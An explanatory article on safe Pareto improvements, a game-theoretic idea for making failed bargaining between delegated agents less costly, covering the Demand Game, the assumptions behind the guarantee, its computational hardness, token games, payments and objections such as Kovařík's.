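# Safe Pareto improvements: guaranteed gains when delegates bargain

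## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and why is the gain guaranteed?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the game that delegates play on behalf of their principals. It leaves every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would have resolved the original game. A principal is a party with a stake in the outcome, such as a company or a government, and a delegate is the person or software agent that decides for the principal. In the central examples, two sides bargain, and each may hold out for the better deal and end up in a fight that neither wanted. An SPI in these examples leaves the bargaining unchanged but makes the fight less harmful.

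Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, computer scientists then at Duke University, introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), a paper for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They published the full version in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the concept is a more rigorous and more general form of an older proposal, surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what its principal cares about.

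### Why a principal may not know what to expect

Game theorists write a simple game as a table. One player's actions label the rows, the other's label the columns, and each cell holds the two payoffs, the row player's first. An action is strictly dominated if some other single action does better for that player whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for everyone. (Many authors also require that somebody gain; Oesterheld and Conitzer allow a tie and call the stronger version strict.)

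Some games are easy to predict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so two competent players will both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. Principals who can bind their delegates to cooperate therefore know that they will gain by doing so. Chicken is harder to predict. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to drive on while the other swerves. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves are both equilibria, and the drivers rank them in opposite order. Choosing between equilibria when the players disagree about them is the problem of equilibrium selection, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

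A principal delegates because the delegate is better placed to choose. A parliament, for example, may appoint a commission of strategists and tell it to get the best result it can, without knowing what the commission will do. Economists who study delegation usually worry that the delegate has interests of her own. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that the delegate pursues whatever payoffs her instructions specify. The remaining problem is that the principal doesn't know what the two sides' delegates will do. She handed over the game because she could not evaluate it properly, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing among equilibria, so she may have no probabilities for their choices. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

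### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and an almost empty desert between them in which geologists have just found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with an army or without one. The parliaments leave the choice to commissions led by Alice and Bob. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs in a draft of December 2021 (the conference paper had put the cost of war at −5 each):

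| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each armed action in this game strictly dominates both unarmed ones. Against an armed neighbour, an armed country gets at least −3 and an unarmed one gets −5. Against an unarmed neighbour, an armed country gets 5 and an unarmed one gets at most 2. Alice and Bob will therefore choose from the top left corner of the table, which is a version of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one country demands and the other gives way. If Alice and Bob each play for the equilibrium that favours their own country, the result is war.

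The parliaments can do better if each tells its commission to use only the unarmed actions, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commission according to those numbers. Each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would face an army and lose 5. Contracts or programs that refer to each other could implement this condition.

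Alice and Bob now face the same strategic problem as before, with envoys in place of armies. Each way of resolving the old problem has a counterpart in the new one:

| Choices of Alice and Bob | True payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates act on without armies | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Alice demands, Bob refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
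| Alice refrains, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes in true value. A clash that would have been worth −3 to each country is now worth 1 to each, a gain of 4. If the delegates would have clashed with probability p, each country gains 4p in expectation. Neither parliament needs to know p to see that this gain cannot be negative.

Suppose both sides play the armed game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands with the same probability q. Alice gets −3q + 2(1 − q) from demanding and 1 − q from refraining. These are equal when q is 1/4, and each side's expected payoff is then 0.75. The instruction adds 4 to each side's payoff in a clash, which happens with probability 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, so it raises each side's expected payoff by 4/16, to 1. One could argue that the parliaments should expect this equilibrium because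 the game is symmetric. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games nobody can say which equilibrium to expect.

The scheme needs the pretence that an unarmed clash means a loss of 3, because without it the bargaining would change. If the delegates acted on the true values, demanding would strictly dominate refraining in the unarmed game (1 against 0 if the other side demands, 2 against 1 if it refrains). Both would demand, so the outcome would always be (1, 1), a peaceful result that amounts to a fixed deal in which each country gets 1.

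A confident country would turn down a fixed deal. If Aliceland expects Bob to give way, it expects 2, so an offer of 1 is a loss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, where neither player will accept an even lottery between the two equilibria if each expects the other to swerve. The same problem can arise when the countries are less confident. Suppose Aliceland puts the chance that it alone demands at 70 percent, the chance that Bobbesia alone demands at 20 percent and the chance of war at 10 percent. It expects 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. If Bobbesia holds the mirror image of these beliefs, it also expects 1.1. The two countries' payoffs add up to at most 2 in every cell of the table, so no fixed deal or lottery can give both of them the 1.1 they already expect. Under the modified instruction, each expects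 1.5. Their beliefs cannot both be right, but both countries can accept the change without settling who is wrong.

A player who wants a better deal also has reason to claim that she expects to win, whatever she really thinks, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe. The unarmed game avoids this problem because players can agree to it without stating a forecast.

### The definition and the two assumptions

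Call the default game G and the modified game G′. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original setting, G′ is a "subset game" of G: it keeps some or all of the actions and may attach different payoffs to them. Write Π(G) for the outcome that the delegates reach when they play G, and u for the principals' true payoffs. The payoffs written into the instructions steer the delegates, but they play no part in judging the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Definition 1 then comes to this:

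- G′ is an SPI on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every principal, with certainty.
- G′ is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one principal has a positive probability of doing strictly better under G′ than under G.

(The printed definition has Π(G′) on both sides of the strict inequality, evidently a slip.)

The delegates will play only one of the two games, so "with certainty" refers to a comparison between what the same delegates would do in each. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 research agenda on SPIs, requires that the change leave everyone at least as well off under every way of playing that the assumptions about the delegates allow. A footnote in the December 2021 draft relates this condition to an ordinary principle of choice. A principal who has several models of her delegates and no probabilities over them can still prefer G′ if it does at least as well under every model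 and better under at least one.

If the delegates could play in any way, almost nothing would pass this test. They might share the desert in the armed game but let Aliceland take it all in the unarmed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out such cases with two assumptions.

Assumption 1 is that the delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game. It can be applied repeatedly, since deleting one action may leave others dominated. Game theorists have rarely questioned this kind of deletion, and Nash equilibrium already implies part of the assumption, because no Nash equilibrium includes an action that repeated deletion removes. The assumption depends on the delegates playing the game once and in the usual way. If Alice and Bob could make binding promises of their own, or played each other repeatedly, a dominated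 action might become sensible.

Assumption 2 is that the delegates make matching choices in isomorphic games, provided the games contain no strictly dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by relabeling the actions and, for each player separately, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Changing the payoffs this way leaves every preference intact, including preferences between gambles. In one example in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, every payoff x in a game of Chicken becomes 2x + 4, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find it plausible that the players would make matching choices in both versions.

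Assumption 2 is that the delegates' choices match along some isomorphism between the games. It can't require a match along every isomorphism. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself if Rock becomes Paper, Paper becomes Scissors and Scissors becomes Rock, so delegates who play Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. The guarantee holds even though the assumption only requires one match, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is a Pareto improvement, all of them are.

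Neither assumption requires the delegates to reach an equilibrium. Alice and Bob may misjudge each other and go to war, and the argument still holds as long as they would misjudge each other in the same way without armies. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer deliberately avoid assuming that players reach a Nash equilibrium, which they find questionable when a game has several equilibria.

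### From the assumptions to the guarantee

An outcome correspondence links the assumptions to the definition. It is a rule Φ that assigns to each outcome of G the set of outcomes of G′ that can go with it. The correspondence holds, written G ~Φ G′, if Π(G′) lies in the set Φ(Π(G)) with certainty. If Φ assigns a single outcome to each outcome of G, knowing what the delegates would do in G is enough to know what they would do in G′. If Φ always assigns every outcome of G′, it gives no information about what they would do in G′. If it assigns the empty set to some outcome of G, the delegates never reach that outcome. A correspondence from G to H and one from H to G′ can be combined into one from G to G′.

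By Theorem 3 in the journal paper, G′ is an SPI on G if and only if there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from G to G′, meaning that every outcome it assigns is at least as good for all principals as the outcome it starts from. If there is such a correspondence, the delegates' choice in G′ is always at least as good for every principal as their choice in G, so G′ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose G′ is an SPI, and let Φ assign to each outcome of G all the outcomes of G′ that are at least as good for everyone. By the definition of an SPI, the delegates' choice in G′ is always in the set that Φ assigns to their choice in G, so Φ is a Pareto-improving correspondence. The proof uses neither assumption about the delegates. The theorem means that one can look for an SPI by combining correspondences that one has reason to believe.

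The argument for the Demand Game has two steps. First, Assumption 1 allows the principals to delete each country's two unarmed actions, which leaves a smaller game, H, with only the armed actions. The correspondence from G to H sends each armed outcome to itself and every outcome with an unarmed country to the empty set. Second, Assumption 2 applies to H and the unarmed game G′ with its instructed payoffs. Neither game has a strictly dominated action, because demanding is better against a country that refrains and worse against one that demands. Their payoffs match cell by cell, and the only isomorphism from H to G′ maps "demand with an army" to "demand without one" and "refrain with an army" to "refrain without one".

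Chaining the two pieces gives a correspondence from G to G′. It maps war, with true payoffs (−3, −3), to the unarmed clash, with true payoffs (1, 1). It maps the other three armed outcomes to unarmed outcomes with the same true payoffs, and it maps the remaining twelve cells of the original table to nothing, since the delegates never reach them. The correspondence is therefore Pareto-improving, and by Theorem 3 the unarmed game is an SPI. It is strict if war had any chance of happening.

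### How much the assumptions can bear

Delegates could satisfy both assumptions at once. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by imagining a book of games. Each page describes one game without strictly dominated actions and recommends an action. Every such game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page, so the book may need infinitely many pages. A delegate who receives a game deletes strictly dominated actions until none remain, finds the matching page, translates the labels and plays the recommended action.

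Such a delegate satisfies Assumption 1 because repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions, in any order, ends in the same game and so leads to the same page. She satisfies Assumption 2 because isomorphic games share a page. If a game matches its page in more than one way, the delegates must break the tie by a common rule. Alice's book and Bob's book may give different advice. Both may recommend demanding on the relevant page, in which case the default game ends in war and the modified game ends in a quarrel between envoys. The argument shows that the assumptions are consistent with each other, but not that real negotiators or software behave like readers of such a book.

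Consistency is also the reason for stopping at strict dominance. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. Discarding such actions sounds nearly as reasonable, and it would make more games comparable, but the result can depend on the order of deletion. A small game shows the trouble:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
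| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we delete Top, Right weakly dominates Left, so the column player never plays Left. If we delete Bottom instead, Left weakly dominates Right, so she never plays Right. An assumption that allowed both deletions would therefore leave her with no strategy to play.

The two assumptions are conservative, so they do not cover some cases that look safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a Demand Game in which one country has a second way of invading, with the same results as the first against an armed neighbour. The duplicate is not strictly dominated, so it stays in the game, which is then no longer isomorphic to the unarmed game. A further assumption about duplicate actions would restore the SPI.

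Assumption 2 is the less secure of the two, and the main objection to it comes from focal points. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate using labels and context that the payoffs leave out. In the Demand Game the labels are an army and an envoy. Suppose Alice and Bob share a strong norm against invading first, so that in the armed game both would refrain and each country would get 1. The norm doesn't apply to sending envoys, so in the unarmed game Alice might demand the desert and Bob might give way. Bobbesia would then fall from 1 to 0 under a change that was supposed to be safe. The instructed payoffs are still isomorphic, and every step of the proof from Assumption 2 onward is valid. The guarantee fails because it depends on the assumptions about the delegates, and Assumption 2 is false in this case.

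Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that where context matters, it should count as additional information alongside the actions and payoffs. Assumption 2 would then either not apply to such games or require the principals to translate the context along with the actions. The paper does not explain how to translate context, and the rest of it assumes that context does not affect the decision. This reply keeps the mathematics valid, but the result applies to fewer situations. Armies and envoys differ in many ways that might matter to negotiators, so a parliament that wanted to rely on the result would need evidence that its own commission and the other side's respond to the payoffs in their contracts and to little else.

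## In which games does one exist, and how hard is it to find?

The method used in the Demand Game works for other games too. Deleting strictly dominated actions until none remain leaves the reduced game. The next step is to look for a better copy of the reduced game inside the full one, by giving each surviving action a stand-in from the full list of actions so that every outcome maps to one that is at least as good for every principal. The delegates then choose among the stand-ins as if the payoffs were still those of the actions they replace. In the Demand Game, the unarmed actions stand in for the armed ones.

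This recipe needs dominated actions. Without them the reduced game is the full game, and the stand-ins can only reshuffle its outcomes. A reshuffle leaves the sum of each player's payoffs over all the cells unchanged, so if no payoff falls, none can rise. Ordinary Chicken therefore has no SPI of this kind. (If one outcome is best for everybody, the principals can simply order it, but Chicken has no such outcome.)

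### The cost of searching

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even for two-player games. A proposed set of stand-ins is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof starts from one of those problems, subgraph isomorphism, which is the problem of deciding whether a larger network of points and links contains a given smaller one. A payoff table can encode a network if its rows and columns both stand for points and a cell holds a higher payoff when its row and column are linked. Roughly, they build a game whose reduced table encodes the small network and whose full table encodes the large one. Choosing a stand-in for each action then means choosing a place in the large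 network for each point in the small one. Because no payoff may fall, points that are linked in the small network must be placed on points that are linked in the large one.

The search is manageable if few actions survive deletion. If a game has m actions across all players and l of them survive, the search time grows no faster than m^l, by Proposition 10 in the journal paper. The Demand Game has m = 8 and l = 4, so the bound is 4,096, though there are only 144 ways to assign distinct stand-ins. With 100 actions and 20 survivors, the bound is 10^40. These results assume that the whole payoff table is written out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is even harder for games described more compactly.

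In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who only has to pick from a given list of games, and who may want to favour one player, all of the players or herself. She assumes some correspondences, each linking the outcomes of two games, and she can rank one game above another if it does better in every combination of outcomes that these assumptions allow. A single permitted combination in which it does worse refutes the ranking, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of games. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether a ranking holds is co-NP-complete, so refutations are easy to check but may be hard to find. Chaining correspondences, as in the proof for the Demand Game, can miss rankings that follow from the assumptions, although under some natural assumptions it finds them all.

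### When only one side changes its instructions

In the Demand Game both parliaments have to change their instructions, but in a unilateral SPI only one principal does. The other principal lets his delegate play as usual, or plays the game himself after seeing the first principal's instruction.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with the Complicated Temptation Game. Two players each deploy a robot to work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots do better if they work on the same project, but Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2. The robots also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can use the resource as intended or try to steal it, and Robot 2 can leave access free or control it tightly, which slows both robots down. Stealing is better for Player 1 whatever Robot 2 does, and if Robot 1 steals, Player 2 prefers tight control. By default, Robot 1 therefore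 steals and Robot 2 controls access tightly, and only the choice of project is hard to predict.

Player 1 can remove the waste by forbidding her robot to steal, since Robot 2 then has no reason to control access. But this changes the proportions between her payoffs from the two projects, so the conflict over projects becomes a new game, and Player 2 may worry that Project 1 is now the likelier result. She therefore also tells her robot to value the projects as it would have under theft and control: 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they split. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so his preferences don't change. The robots now face the same conflict as before, and each way of resolving it is at least as good for both players as it was originally.

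If only Player 1 can commit, she could forgo an SPI and order her robot to work honestly on Project 1, leaving Player 2 to respond as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this analysis is right in many cases, but they point out that the other player may retaliate against a commitment that leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or destroy it. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost nothing, yet in experiments people often settle on an equal split. A unilateral SPI doesn't leave the other player worse off, so it gives them no such reason to retaliate.

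### Token games

If the principals can't find a better copy of the reduced game, they can build one using a token game. The delegates choose among labels that have no effect by themselves, and the principals commit in advance to translate each combination of labels into a real outcome or a lottery over real outcomes. For example, in the Demand Game without the unarmed actions, the delegates choose tokens as if the usual payoffs applied, including −3 each for a clash. But if both choose the "demand" token, both countries actually refrain and get 1 each.

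The search becomes easy because the principals can treat each outcome separately. An outcome is wasteful if some lottery over the game's outcomes is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The principals replace each wasteful outcome with such a lottery and leave the others unchanged. If the delegates can't reach any wasteful outcome, there is no strict SPI. Checking whether an outcome is wasteful means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time, so the whole search does too.

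This requires more coordination. The delegates must reveal their tokens and then act together on the result, without changing what the outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the last condition could fail in Chicken, where the winner earns admiration for accepting a grave risk.

Tokens also can't capture every gain. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example for Proposition 16, a game reduces to a version of Chicken with equilibria worth (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each player also has a dominated action, and if both took it they would get (3, 3). If the delegates reach each equilibrium half the time, both principals average 2 and would be better off with a sure 3. But both equilibria are efficient, meaning that neither can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. An SPI therefore has to leave them as they are, and the average stays at (2, 2). Principals who know the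 odds and agree on them should take the (3, 3) and give up the guarantee.

Theorem 15 gives conditions under which an SPI can match a given improvement in the average. The conditions use two lines on a plot of a two-player game's feasible payoffs, with Player 1's payoffs on the horizontal axis. Player 1's line joins the points on the upper edge of the feasible region directly above the lowest and highest payoffs that Player 1 gets in any outcome the delegates might reach. Player 2's line is drawn the same way with the axes swapped. If no feasible point is at least as good for both players as every reachable outcome, an SPI can deliver any improvement that lies below both lines. In the example, both lines run from (0, 4) to (4, 0), and (3, 3) lies above them. If there is such a point, the principals can send every outcome there, so an improvement only has to lie below one of the lines, or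 below the part of the edge that is at least as good for both players as every reachable outcome.

### Promises that others can check

So far the delegates have acted on payoffs that are not their principals' own. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that verifying this requires close inspection of a delegate's reasoning, which is impossible when a person with a stake in the game makes the decision in their own head. Their paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead studies promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game. Courts or reputation could enforce such promises, and the players need no delegates.

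The simplest promise, called disarmament, is to give up certain actions. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament that is an SPI is NP-complete. Even checking a particular disarmament is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels.

Token games still work, but the players now value each token outcome at exactly the payoff it delivers, so they can no longer improve one bad outcome and leave the others unchanged. In Chicken, for example, if a double Dare led to a good outcome, both players would dare. To preserve the game's strategic structure, they have to replace every payoff v with mv + b, where m is positive.

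Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default each claims the disputed part of it, either by sending its navy or by announcement. The outcomes are worth (2, 2) if both announce, (5, 0) or (0, 5) if only one sends its navy, and (−10, −10) if both do. Each country could also claim the whole seaway. Those claims are dominated, but they make payoffs of (8, −1) and (−1, 8) available. A lottery with chances of 2/3 and 1/3 over that pair is worth (5, 2), which improves on (5, 0). Other lotteries improve the remaining outcomes, so that each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. War, for instance, becomes an even lottery between war and joint control, worth −4 to each side. (The workshop version prints −5.5 here, which does not fit the formula.)

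Deciding whether an SPI exists takes polynomial time if tokens can stand for lotteries. If each token outcome must stand for a single real outcome, it still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. The paper's third kind of promise applies when players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If all players can do this and commit to act on what they learn, an SPI exists whenever the reduced game contains a wasteful outcome, which makes this promise as powerful as the 2022 token games. If only one player can commit in this way, finding an SPI is NP-hard.

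### Payments, burnt utility and bets

In a two-player game, a rescaling that makes neither player worse off must leave the payoffs of an efficient outcome unchanged, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs of a player unchanged leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged. Two reachable efficient outcomes with different payoffs therefore rule out an SPI, and Chicken has two such outcomes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for ways around this by giving the players more things to promise.

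Their opening example, Chicken with Concede, uses payments. Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for Player 2, so she never concedes by default and the players are left with Chicken. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no outcome of the reduced game totals more than 6. The players agree to a token game in which each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

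| Tokens (Player 1, Player 2) | Default payoffs | New payoffs | How the players deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays her 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays her 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays her 4 |

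Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so neither player is worse off in any row, and both can accept the token game even if each expects to get 5 by default. The first row shows the drawback of using true payoffs. The players could easily avoid the crash, but they must keep a real chance of it so that daring stays dangerous.

With payments, the players can divide an outcome's total payoff as they like, so feasibility depends only on the total. Only outcomes with the highest total in the game leave no room for improvement. SPIs can therefore exist even in some games without dominated actions. Suppose the outcomes of Chicken are worth (−9, −9), (6, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Only (6, 1) reaches the maximum total of 7. Each of Player 1's payoffs v can become 0.8v + 1.2, which keeps her 6 the same and raises the rest, while Player 2's payoffs don't change.

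In general, payments allow an SPI if no reachable outcome has the maximum total payoff. If some do, payments allow an SPI only if one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is her highest or lowest reachable one, and she has at least one other reachable payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility without loss or limit, which is reasonable for firms that care about money but much less so for countries at war.

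Burning utility means promising to throw away some of one's own payoff. This can raise one player's payoff without raising the other's. In one example, payoffs of (4, 0) have to become (5, 0) to keep the game's structure. The players can't reach (5, 0) directly, so they play for (5, 5) and Player 2 burns her 5. If two players have no SPI through ordinary token games, burning can only produce one that benefits a single player. For both burning and payments, linear programming can determine whether an SPI exists and find the best ones.

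Payments between the players don't help in Chicken with outcomes (−9, −9), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3), because three of the four outcomes already have the maximum total of 6. The players can instead agree always to play an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever the tokens, and sell an outside bettor a security that pays the difference between 6 and the total the tokens would have given. The security pays 24 after a double Dare and nothing otherwise. To cover the 24, the players both swerve and each pays the bettor 12, which leaves each with −9 as before. They split the sale price whatever happens, so both gain if the security sells for any positive price.

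A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6, values the security at 2/3. At that price, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in the game. The bettor must estimate probabilities and may lose money, but has no stake in the bargaining and so no reason to misstate the estimates. The scheme fails only if all reachable outcomes have the same total and no deleted outcome has a higher one.

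It also requires that the players make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to dare. The bettor must have no influence on play, and the price must stay hidden until the game is over so that it doesn't change what the players expect of each other. Enforcement looks like the weakest point, since two players who have just avoided a crash would owe a stranger 24.

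### How often the methods work in random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared every method except outside bets on 350,000 random two-player games: 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game they recorded whether a strict SPI existed and how much the best one added to the players' total payoff, treating all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely. The baseline was agreement on a single outcome or lottery at least as good as every outcome the players might reach. They tested the 2022 method in its original form, with payments, and with permission to copy actions so that delegates can treat the copies differently.

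| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New payoffs for delegates (2022) | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New payoffs, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| New payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token games | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token games, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token games, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

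Token games with payments yield an SPI far more often than the other methods, but in 71 percent of those cases only one player can gain. Both players can gain in about 13 percent of all games, barely more than the 12 percent for new payoffs with payments. The mean gains appear to count games without an SPI as zero. If so, the average gain where an SPI exists is about 0.33 for token games with payments and 0.58 for a single agreed outcome, so payments mostly add small improvements.

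The ranking is similar with normally distributed payoffs. The frequencies rise if the players may also delete actions that a lottery over other actions strictly dominates. Token games with payments then work in 51.6 percent of games, and ordinary token games work in 13.5 percent instead of 9.0. The hardness result for the 2022 method mattered little at these sizes because a standard depth-first search was fast enough. The main run took about 17 hours on a laptop.

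The percentages are weak evidence of how often real disputes allow an SPI. Payoffs drawn independently rarely produce anything like the Demand Game, where every armed outcome has a matching unarmed one, and fewer actions are dominated in larger random tables. A negotiator would need to know whether her dispute has unused options that are better for both sides, such as sending envoys instead of armies.

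## Would each party choose to use one?

By definition, all the principals are at least as well off if they all adopt the same SPI, but that doesn't settle whether each of them would choose to. Aliceland might prefer to keep its army while Bobbesia disarms, or insist on an SPI that suits it better. It might also accept the SPI and then send a more stubborn negotiator, since a clash no longer means war.

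### Programs that read each other

Conditional instructions remove the temptation to stay armed. Game theorists study them with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it chooses an action. In 1984, R. Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

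Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same device for SPIs. Each principal submits a program that plays the SPI if all the programs are identical. If one principal submits something else, the others' programs hold that principal to their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a principal who responds as well as possible. By Theorem 1 in the journal paper, these programs form a Nash equilibrium if the default game gives every principal at least their minimax payoff. A principal who complies then does at least as well as in the default game, while one who deviates gets no more than their minimax payoff.

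In the Demand Game, Bobbesia can hold Aliceland to 0 by demanding the desert with an army, since Aliceland's best reply is to refrain with an army. Every outcome of the unarmed game is worth at least 0 to both countries, so neither gains by submitting a different program. The punishment can also hurt Bobbesia, because both countries get −3 if Aliceland demands anyway.

But many other outcomes are equilibria too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point to folk theorems, a family of results showing that commitments of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum they can secure alone. In the Demand Game, for example, one pair of programs gives the desert to Aliceland and another gives it to Bobbesia. Theorem 1 shows that neither country would abandon an SPI it expects the other to adopt, but it gives them no reason to expect this SPI rather than some other arrangement.

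### The SPI selection problem

The parties may also face the SPI selection problem, where they disagree about which SPI to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a Demand Game with a second way of demanding without an army. If both countries use it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. Suppose this is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Whenever the delegates would have gone to war, the original SPI makes each country better off by 4, while an SPI that uses the new option makes Aliceland better off by 5 and Bobbesia by 3. If each country insists on the SPI it prefers, they play the default game and may go to war.

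Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can gain without winning this argument. It can submit what they call a "dove-ish" instruction, which accepts any SPI the other side demands as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia would then gain 3 instead of 4 from each avoided war, which is still much better than nothing.

Complying with the other side's demand works well when every available SPI helps both sides a good deal, but token games allow more lopsided SPIs. For example, the countries could replace war with a lottery that gives the desert to Aliceland with probability 0.4 and otherwise lets Aliceland invade an unarmed Bobbesia. The lottery is worth 3.8 to Aliceland and −3 to Bobbesia. It is efficient, so it cannot be safely improved further, and Bobbesia gains nothing. Compliance also fails if both countries wait for the other's demand, because then neither names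 an SPI.

### When conflict becomes cheaper

If the parties agree on an SPI, each will expect a failed negotiation to do less harm, so each has reason to demand more, much as an insured driver has reason to take more risks. The other side can foresee this and refuse to agree to the SPI.

Vojtěch Kovařík made this his main objection in *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021). In his example, a merchant sends a caravan along a road where bandits demand a share of the goods. By default the bandits are armed and the caravan gives in. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed, which spares both sides some damage. But the merchant chooses the caravan's orders, and he knows about the SPI when he does so. The merchant's payoffs come first:

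| | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI and come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan has orders to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan has orders to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the bandits will be unarmed, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist (9 rather than 4). If the caravan will resist, the bandits still prefer to come unarmed (−1 rather than −2). In the only equilibrium, the bandits get −1, although they got 3 before the SPI was an option.

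Few people will mind if the bandits then give up and become farmers. But Kovařík also considers a version in which the second party is useful, such as a group of rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers foresee the merchant's orders and leave, the merchant stops using the road. The merchant's payoff falls from 3 to 0, and the rangers' from 3 to 1. Kovařík adds that this can happen without anyone planning it, because principals may slowly come to favor delegates who bargain harder, or competition may select for such delegates.

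Oesterheld agreed that the parties must not let the SPI influence their other decisions, but he thought they could often manage this. For example, each party could send a lawyer who is paid according to the payoffs of the modified game. A client might beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore her. She could still hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with, though Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is.

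DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two conditions that a party might impose before it takes part:

- Participation independence: the other agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the party had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: the other agent's demands are the same as they would have been if that agent had known in advance that the party would not take part.

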